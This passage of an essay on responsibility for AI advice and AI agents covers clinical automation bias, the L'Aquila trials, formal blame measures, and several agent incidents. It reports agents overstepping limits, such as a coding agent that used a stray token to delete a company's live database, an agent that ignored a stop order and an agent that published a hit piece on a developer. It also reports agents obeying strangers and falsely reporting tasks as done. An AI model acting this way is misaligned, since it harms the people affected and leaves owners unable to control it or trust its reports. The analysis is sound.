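How much the practitioner's responsibility weakens depends on the penalty for departing from the advice. Having to write a two-sentence justification does not excuse harming a patient. A real threat of dismissal is closer to the threat of death that excuses Braham and van Hees's bank teller, though losing a job is a much smaller loss than dying. The employer who made the threat takes on at least part of the blame.

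Pressure also comes from outside the employer. Iong's worry about malpractice claims applies here too, and in studies, mock jurors have judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had flagged. If a hospital punishes disagreement and still names the nurse as the responsible professional, she is close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled.

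Written policies on how staff document, challenge and override AI outputs would help. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews with 22 health professionals that institutions need such policies.

### Is better checking enough?

One could reply that all of this calls for better checking but does not remove the practitioner's duty to check. Many of the 40 people Nouis and colleagues interviewed would probably agree, since 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes. Twenty-three thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution, so at least 11 must have held both views.

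These views are compatible, but they don't settle how responsibility should be divided. A doctor who signs treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" when the advice is wrong. Another feared that patients would blame the doctor rather than the system for invasive tests it had wrongly recommended. The numbers are only a rough guide to opinion, since the study covered one trust, 18 of the 58 people invited did not take part, and junior staff in the focus groups may have hesitated to contradict their seniors.

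The reply is strongest for automation bias, because practitioners can check the advice, and some do so better than others. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The report on the diagnostic copilot mentions recent work suggesting that doctors trained in AI benefit more from language models. Predicting the rough answer before seeing the computer's, as Engelhardt advises, might also help, though the mammography experiment did not test this. But even very experienced radiologists had a high error rate, and explanations are unreliable, so telling practitioners to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

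For the other failures, the practitioner often can't improve the checking herself. Only the hospital can compare the sepsis program's predictions across thousands of patients, allow more time for each scan or stop punishing overrides. The practitioner still has a duty to make the checks she can and report those she can't, but it is unfair to blame her for omitting a check that her employer made impossible.

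### The L'Aquila earthquake

Software cannot answer for its advice, but human advisers can. Italian courts had to decide how far they should after an earthquake in 2009.

Small tremors had shaken the area around L'Aquila, a town in central Italy, for months. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon gas, warned that a strong earthquake was near, but geologists considered his method unsound. After a tremor of magnitude 4.1 on 30 March, the national Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day.

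A few hours before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a recorded television interview that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were discharging energy, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The interview aired after the meeting, and he did not correct it at the press conference that followed. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the experts, later said he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed* reports the experts' conclusion that the tremors did not make a major earthquake more likely.

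Local people customarily left their houses after a strong tremor in case a worse one followed. On the night of 5 April, two tremors of about magnitude 4 struck at 22:48 and 00:39. At 03:32, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Billi agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, as Physics Today (2013) reported, though the press often described the offence as failing to predict it. He thought the defendants could have foreseen the risk, and he blamed them for ignoring relevant studies and joining a "media operation" to reassure the public. According to Crispi, Billi also attributed the statements made at the meeting to all seven and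 did not appoint independent experts to establish what seismologists could have known.

The appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014. It examined each person's statements separately and distinguished the scientific assessment from what officials had told the public. It found no evidence that a better assessment had been possible at the time, and held that informing the public was the department's job. De Bernardinis remained guilty over 13 of the 29 deaths because of his public statements. Mackinnon (2014) reports that the court reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that by the end of the original trial the prosecutor had called him a "victim" of the seismologists' superficial analysis, which is nearly the opposite of the appeal judges' view.

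The court rejected the defence's argument that the victims' free choice to stay indoors broke the causal link between the interview and their deaths. It reasoned that information someone believes can be a reason for her choice and so a cause of it. Billi had relied on an anthropologist's theory of how official messages shape behaviour, which the appeal judges rejected as scientifically unproven. They relied instead on common experience that people take official statements seriously when science seems to support them. They then asked whether each victim used to go outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis and had stayed indoors as a result. This probably explains why they convicted him over some deaths and not others.

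On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest criminal court rejected the remaining challenges to the acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the national geophysics institute. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The result fits the two conditions for blame fairly well. The experts could not have known that the earthquake was coming, and they did not control what De Bernardinis told a television station. He chose to speak, and he could have found out that the scientists had no basis for ruling out danger. He recorded the interview before the meeting, so he could not have been reporting its conclusions. The victims he misled were rather like the radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen, since they gave up a sensible precaution of their own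 for what seemed to be expert advice.

In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro argues that the final judgment still stretched the law of negligence to blame one person for a collective failure of organisation. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict appropriate but warned seismologists not to treat it as a vindication, telling Physics World that "a technically correct prediction that is not used correctly is not a good prediction."

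In a later civil case, judges refused compensation to the families of seven students who died in the earthquake. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges attributed the deaths to the students' incautious decisions, not to the experts' meeting, and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs.

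## What changes when the system takes the action

The Italian appeal judges could ask whether each victim had heard the official reassurance and stayed indoors because of it, since the victims made their own decisions between the advice and the harm. An AI agent's output can take effect without anyone making such a decision.

### From a goal to an effect

After a person gives an agent a goal, the agent's language model writes a plan and then a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a purchasing system or a command line. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes another request. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or something stops it.

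The language model still produces only text, but a program reads it and acts on it in the practitioner's place.

The chemist using the toxicity predictor reads the 0.8, picks a test, looks up the reagents, places the order and starts the bench work. At each step he could notice that two of the reagents react with each other. With the agent, he sets a goal and permissions in the evening and interprets the finished result in the morning. He never decides to place the order, so if he is to blame for it, the fault must lie in the goal he set, the permissions he gave or his failure to monitor the agent.

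Permissions are hard to judge in advance, because each one covers every act the tool allows, including acts the person granting it never considered. For example, an agent with permission to order reagents is also allowed to order two that react dangerously with each other.

Watching an agent is also hard because software works so fast. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an alleged case in which a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A reviewer could at best have examined the command that started the deletions. Some effects, like the vapour, can't be undone.

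An agent may also hand part of the work to other agents, each with its own loop. The chemist's agent might pass the choice of supplier to one agent and the bench schedule to another without the chemist knowing that either exists. Neither would necessarily receive the safety warning he typed in his first instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where programmers test changes away from live data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

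The agent's login details for the staging environment didn't match. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, which gives software access to a service much as a password does. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, its cloud host. The agent used it to send Railway one request to delete the volume, or storage unit, that held the company's live database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, all within nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

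The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

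A programmer whose coding assistant could only make suggestions might have received the same bad one and run it, since people also delete databases by mistake. But she would have seen the deletion command before it ran, and everyone would have known afterwards who ran it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

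Railway had built its tools on that assumption. Customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the API, which software uses, took effect immediately, and customers' scripts had long relied on that. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

The table sets out each party's position. The second and third columns are judgements based on the published accounts.

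| Party | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | How readily the model takes destructive steps that nobody requested | That the model would sometimes guess wrongly, but not this token or volume | ABC News asked for comment and printed none |
| Anysphere (tool maker) | Cursor's standing instructions and approval prompts | That its agent might run destructive commands, given earlier complaints | ABC News asked for comment and printed none |
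| Railway (cloud host) | What each token allowed, and whether a deletion needed confirmation or allowed an undo | That agents would use its API, since it was promoting a service to connect them | Blamed a "rogue customer AI", admitted that its token screen was unclear, and changed the API |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Where it kept the token, which files the agent could read, and whether it had backups elsewhere | That an agent might find a token on disk, and that deleting a volume deletes its backups | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's part for later |
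| The person who gave the task (user) | The instruction, the approval settings and how closely to watch | That agents sometimes take odd steps | Nothing separate from Crane's statements for the company |

Even reporters had trouble keeping these parties apart, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that he had no idea it could delete anything, and that every Railway token in effect had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than it needed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes his post as appearing to admit some culpability. Abdelwahab's concession gives PocketOS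 a fair excuse about the token. PocketOS has a weaker excuse about the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes them. Crane calls that sentence "buried", but his position is similar to that of John, who also had a booklet he hadn't read.

When some social media users told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Nobody at PocketOS meant to grant this permission, but an agent's effective permissions include every credential it can reach, and the company controlled which files the agent could access.

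Railway may have had warning before the PocketOS deletion that an agent asked to diagnose a problem could delete data. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo complained that Railway's own built-in agent had deleted a database when asked only to analyse a connection error. The complaint is unverified and its date is unclear, so it may have come after the PocketOS deletion.

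Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he published the reply as a written confession. The reply lists several errors, such as guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, although the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API, not git. The reply may describe the mistakes correctly, but the model generated it afterwards, in response to an accusing question, so it is poor evidence of what produced the deletion. It is also not an account in Bovens's sense, because the agent has nothing to lose. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory and that the services an agent calls must enforce the limits.

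Railway has since done some of this. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that customers can now undo deletions through the API for 48 hours. Railway has also put the human decision back entirely for one command that deletes files, by blocking AI agents from running it.

Nobody at the five parties chose to delete the database, but several of them could easily have made the deletion less likely. Braham and van Hees require only that for the avoidance part of control. The case therefore looks more like diffused responsibility than a responsibility gap.

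### An attack with no visible owner

The parties in the PocketOS case were known and could argue with one another in public. But when an agent targeted a volunteer programmer in February 2026, nobody could identify the agent's owner.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change to speed up the code. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Shambaugh closed the proposal and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. To write the post, the agent behind the account had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

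The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts. Its owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He had set the agent to find projects and propose changes on a schedule, and mostly sent it short messages, such as "Respond how you want." He says he did not order the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh thinks this is probably true.

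The owner's ignorance is a weak excuse. He gave the agent a personality file with instructions not to stand down or let people intimidate it, and then let it publish without review. If he can be blamed only for what he specifically foresaw, he might have an excuse for the post, but hardly for what followed. He says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the post appeared, although he could have stopped it at any time.

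The owner meets the conditions for blame reasonably well, at least for those six days, but he has largely escaped accountability. He has offered an explanation and an apology, but no forum can question him by name or impose a penalty. He had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that he then deleted the agent's virtual machine, which leaves outsiders little evidence to check his story against.

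In a second incident in the same affair, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that contained quotations fabricated by AI, then withdrew it, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports. AI had again produced false or hostile text about a real dispute, but this time readers knew which publisher was accountable for it.

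### Nine kinds of unaccountability

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the matplotlib case to illustrate a broader theory. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible as long as the arrangement lasts, which they call "constitutive" unaccountability. They derived 20 themes in nine categories from 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals.

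| Category | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads through teams, suppliers and sub-agents, or a powerful company escapes the rules |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building systems don't know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain what the system did or trace it to a person |
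| Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand blame or learn from punishment |
| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or knowledge of it decays as staff and models change |
| Accountability displacement | Parties shift blame to one another, to the software or to somebody without real authority |
| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond anyone's control |
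| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability |

Seventeen of the 20 themes were found in OpenClaw. Its supply chain alone includes framework developers, model companies, add-on authors and individual owners, and its licence disclaims liability throughout the chain.

They also describe "inverted anthropomorphism". Normally people know that a system is artificial and who runs it, but may blame the system anyway. In the matplotlib case, the agent had a human-seeming identity on GitHub, X and its own blog, while its owner was invisible. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog, so readers had read its version of events first.

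The classification is useful for finding weak points, but the claim of impossibility is narrower than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes, and arrangements can change quickly. Railway, for example, altered its API within a week. Two of the categories, sanction incapacity and moral incapacity, mainly concern the machine. They leave nobody accountable only if no person can be held accountable in its place. One interviewee compared this to being bitten by a dog and suing its owner.

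The score of 17 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. An ordinary open-source project with many contributors and the same licence would probably show several of the themes too. The assessment relied on three public sources, one of them Shambaugh's account of the attack.

### Agents that obey strangers

The comparison with a dog works best if the owner can control the animal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents kept to their owners' authority. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

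The study documents eleven cases of failure. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client, and it did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not.

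Both kinds of failure affect the owner's responsibility. If a stranger can redirect the agent, the owner has less control than the settings suggest. If the agent's reports are false, the owner may read them all and still not know what it has done.

Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Agents at that level can carry out defined sub-tasks, such as sending email, but can't reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence or when they should defer to their owner. A level 3 agent would recognise these situations and hand control to a person. This complicates accountability, because the agents had enough access to do serious damage but couldn't reliably tell when to ask for help first.

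The study shows that such failures happen but does not measure how often. The researchers were looking for them, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. The agents resisted some attacks, including requests to help forge emails. They seldom pursued goals unprompted, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. For ordinary users, the false reports are therefore more worrying than the idea of an agent pursuing its own plan, since even an owner who gives careful instructions depends on those reports.

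### The person who clicks "approve"

One remedy is to make the agent ask a person before it acts. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner before any deletion. If the agent had asked clearly about the live database, the database would very likely have survived. But an approver is responsible in the way the biochemist was for her protein only if he can judge what he is approving and is free to refuse.

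One difficulty is approval fatigue, the decline in a user's attention as approval requests pile up. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. The user would have to read for more than five and a half hours to be sure of catching the dangerous one. After a few hundred harmless requests, he will probably start approving them without reading.

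Companies have a motive to let users approve an agent's requests without reading them. Information Age cites a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which roughly 86% said that agents required more work in manual oversight than they saved. Rubrik sells security products, so it benefits from such a result. The survey also doesn't measure how often users approve requests unread.

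The approver may also lack context. The request to Railway identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to mark it as live data. A user who believed the agent was working in the staging environment could have read the whole request and still approved the deletion. If the agent has passed the work to a second agent, the approver may see only the first agent's summary.

Sometimes an agent keeps acting after a user tells it to stop. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted that the feature meant to restrict the agent had a critical bug.

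An approver in any of these positions can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose condition they didn't understand. They made serious errors, but blaming only them hides the role of the design, which made them take over at that moment.

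An approval log can have the same effect. It may show that an employee approved a deletion at 16:02, but not that it was his 300th request of the day or that the screen gave him only an identifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related theme, nominal responsibility, in which people are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene. They found only six passages about it in the papers and interviews they analyzed, fewer than for any other theme, so the case for it rests more on reasoning and individual accidents than on broad evidence.

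A person who approves an agent's actions still deserves blame for some approvals. If the screen shows that the agent is about to permanently delete the live database, and he has time to read the warning and can refuse without penalty, then approving the deletion is his decision. If the screen shows him hundreds of identifiers a day, most of the blame belongs to the vendor who designed the approval prompt and the employer who knew how he was working.

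## Whether anyone is responsible, and how shares are calculated

When an employee approves a deletion through a badly designed prompt, the vendor that designed the prompt and the employer that made him use it can both say they knew nothing of that particular deletion. If everyone involved has an excuse like this, there may be nobody to blame. If several of them do deserve blame, somebody has to work out how much each deserves.

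### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that nobody is to blame comes from Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals settle who is responsible. Someone who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

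His argument about learning machines goes as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she met the control and knowledge conditions.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine works too fast, has more information than the supervisor, or runs where no expert is available.
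4. Therefore, nobody can fairly take the blame for some of the things it does.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Mathematicians may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but nobody can use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a given morning. Better programming would not remove every error, because the lift has to make errors to learn.

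Another example is an output-only model that diagnoses lung cancer, built for places without a senior pathologist. Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because those places have no such expert. If he is right, advice that nobody can check can create a responsibility gap even when the software doesn't act.

Most current AI agents don't fit his description exactly, because the language models inside them usually stop learning once they are in use. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, lists other reasons agents are hard to predict: errors, fabricated information, goals that drift from what the user wanted, and instructions that outsiders plant in material the agent reads. He concludes that neither the developer nor the user can foresee what an agent will do, and that the agent has no legal personhood or intent.

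Krook also points out that agents can hire people. On RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs, one agent posted a job for someone to bring a Pepsi to its user outside a club in Barcelona. A courier hired this way might deliver a parcel without knowing that the delivery was part of a crime. The courier would then be a human taking the last step without the knowledge that would make her responsible for it.

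### Weapons and four kinds of gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and the commander who sent it did not choose this target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

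Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that both philosophers described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody involved in a road crash could individually have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell her patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
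| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A contractor can't or won't disclose why a state's welfare software failed |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | An engineering manager considers only the technical benefits of a product |

A remedy for one gap may do little for the others. If the university in the laboratory case published a complete log of the agent's actions, the cleaner would get an explanation, but the log might not show that anyone deserved blame.

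Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. They trace it to the problem of many hands, which AI makes worse. The PocketOS deletion seems closest to a gap in active responsibility, since apparently no party had considered itself responsible for dealing with an agent that had a stray token.

### Replies to the argument

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

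For many critics, the main point is that a company decides to release a system it can't predict, and a deployer decides what the system may do. These critics think people can be to blame for an act they didn't control if they controlled whether others faced the risk and knew roughly what the risk was. On this view, the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post is to blame for how he set it up, even if he couldn't have predicted the post.

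Philosophers dispute how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it, and the strength of this reply depends on the answer. The reply is also weaker if releasing the system was reasonable. If the benefits were large, the tests were thorough, and the developer warned its users, then the developer did nothing wrong in choosing to take the risk, even if someone was hurt.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. He therefore rejects the fixed conditions for blame that Matthias starts from. His view is plausible for practices such as demanding explanations and correcting faults, but less convincing for blame, since the injured cleaner may still have nobody to resent.

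Peter Königs (2022) argues that believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs, or shown why anyone should worry about it if it does. The first challenge casts doubt on the step from an unpredictable machine to the conclusion that nobody is to blame. If that step often fails, gaps may be rare.

Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, Simpson and Müller point out that a bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would likewise accept AI if it reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person, and failed as rarely as the technology allowed.

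One of Matthias's own examples supports them. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. It's hard to see why the same loss should be more troubling when learning software steers the vehicle.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users, so the excuse "we took reasonable precautions" is hard to test. They also warn that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm.

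Together, the replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described. The remaining gap covers harm from a system that people had good reason to release and used with reasonable care. People neglected fairly easy precautions in both the PocketOS deletion and the attack on Shambaugh, so neither case falls within it.

A gap may also arise because control and knowledge belong to different people, as in the laboratory case. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) recommends that at least one person keep both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. If nobody has both, the question is how to compare each party's contribution.

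### How failures combine

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a party's conduct came to deciding an outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for this party's conduct to decide the outcome. A party whose conduct was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. If one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won 10–1. A voter's choice decides the result only after five others switch, making it 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each of them scores 1. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter scores 1/501.

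These scores are not shares of a whole. The six winning voters in the 6–5 vote have a combined score of 6.

Suppose three parties failed in the laboratory case. The developer did not train the model to check whether reagents react. The university let the agent make purchases without confirmation, and the chemist set no safety limits in his instruction. Their scores depend on which of these failures were needed to cause the injury.

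| What it took to cause the injury | Developer | University | Chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one of them | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The chemist's failure and one of the others | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the injury required all three failures, each party could have prevented it by acting properly, so *k* is 0. If any one failure was enough, a party's conduct would have made a difference only if the other two had acted properly, so *k* is 2.

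More generally, if *f* parties failed and any *m* of their failures were enough to cause the harm, each scores 1/(*f* − *m* + 1). When 20 parties fail and the harm required all 20 failures, each still scores 1. On this measure, each party's responsibility falls as the number of redundant failures rises, regardless of how many parties were involved.

The loss at PocketOS probably required at least three things: an agent that guessed, a powerful token within its reach, and an API that deleted data immediately. If so, the parties behind them each score 1. This is typical of systems with several layers of protection, because harm occurs only if every layer fails, so whoever neglected one layer could have prevented it. Layers therefore make accidents less likely without reducing anyone's responsibility on this measure.

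Dividing a bill requires shares that add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern mention work on such a measure, based on the Shapley value from game theory. To calculate it, one adds the failures one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each party's failure finally causes the harm. Each party's share is 1/3 in the first three rows of the table.

In the last row, the chemist's share is 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each. These shares do shrink as more parties join, even if every failure was necessary for the harm. Which measure to use therefore depends on whether someone wants to know who could have prevented the harm or how to divide its cost.

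The scores also depend on which alternatives the analyst considers possible, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) shows with another voting example. One voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter has to cast all her votes for the same candidate, the second voter makes no difference and scores 0. If she could have split them 500–500, his vote would have decided the result, so he scores 1/2. Similarly, a vendor's score may depend on whether the analyst thinks the university could realistically have configured the agent differently.

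### What each party believed

Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that a degree of responsibility assumes everything relevant is known. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. For each situation a party considered possible before acting, they multiply the party's degree of responsibility by the probability the party gave that situation, then add the results to get the degree of blame.

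In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a program recommends doses of a blood thinner for adults. A doctor uses it for a child, and the dose harms him. The harm required both the developer's release of the program and the doctor's decision, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Before the release, the developer thought there was a 2% chance that this hospital would harm a child in this way. The doctor saw the recommended dose, knew her patient was a child, and thought there was a 40% chance of harm.

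- Developer: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02
- Doctor: 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

The doctor's degree of blame is 20 times the developer's, entirely because she knew more about this patient.

Suppose instead that an agent sets the doses overnight. When the doctor switches it on, she thinks there is a 3% chance that it will harm a patient in this way. Her degree of responsibility is still 1, but her degree of blame falls to 0.03. Nobody has a higher degree of blame, because the agent removed the step at which someone would have looked at this dose for this child and had good reason to expect harm.

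If the developer sells the program to 200 hospitals, and the program has an independent 2% chance of harming a child at each, the chance of harm at one or more hospitals is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. The developer's degree of blame is therefore about 0.98 for harm to at least one child, although it is only 0.02 for the harm to this child. This supports the critics who consider the release itself blameworthy, unless the program's benefits justified the risk.

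Calculating blame from what people actually believed would also excuse ignorance. If a drug's side effects kill a patient, a doctor who had never heard of them has a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a court to use the beliefs she should have had. If the medical literature describes the danger and a blood pressure test would have revealed it, her degree of blame is high. The same reasoning applies to a deployer who never looked into what agents do with stray credentials. The formula can't determine how much he should have known, so it doesn't settle the dispute about reasonable care.

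### Procedures without gaps or diffusion

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, ask whether an institution can tell in advance that a procedure will always leave exactly one party responsible for a bad outcome. In their model, each party acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier parties did. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have guaranteed a better outcome, whatever the later parties did. A procedure is gap-free if every bad outcome leaves at least one party responsible, and diffusion-free if none leaves more than one.

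In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Each can wear red, white or blue.

| Order of choice | Who is responsible if no costumes match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody, since none of them can guarantee a match | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, since either could have matched Ann | Diffusion |
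| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann, since she could have matched either man | Neither |

Changing the order doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first, but it can't guarantee clemency because the governor may refuse. The governor can't overrule the board's refusal. So if the board refuses and the state executes an innocent prisoner, neither the board nor the governor is responsible under this definition.

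If both would have refused, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each 1/2. The two approaches also differ in the laboratory case. If the injury required all three failures, each party could have guaranteed that there would be no injury, so there is diffusion of responsibility. If any one failure was enough and all three parties failed, there is a responsibility gap, though Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each party 1/3.

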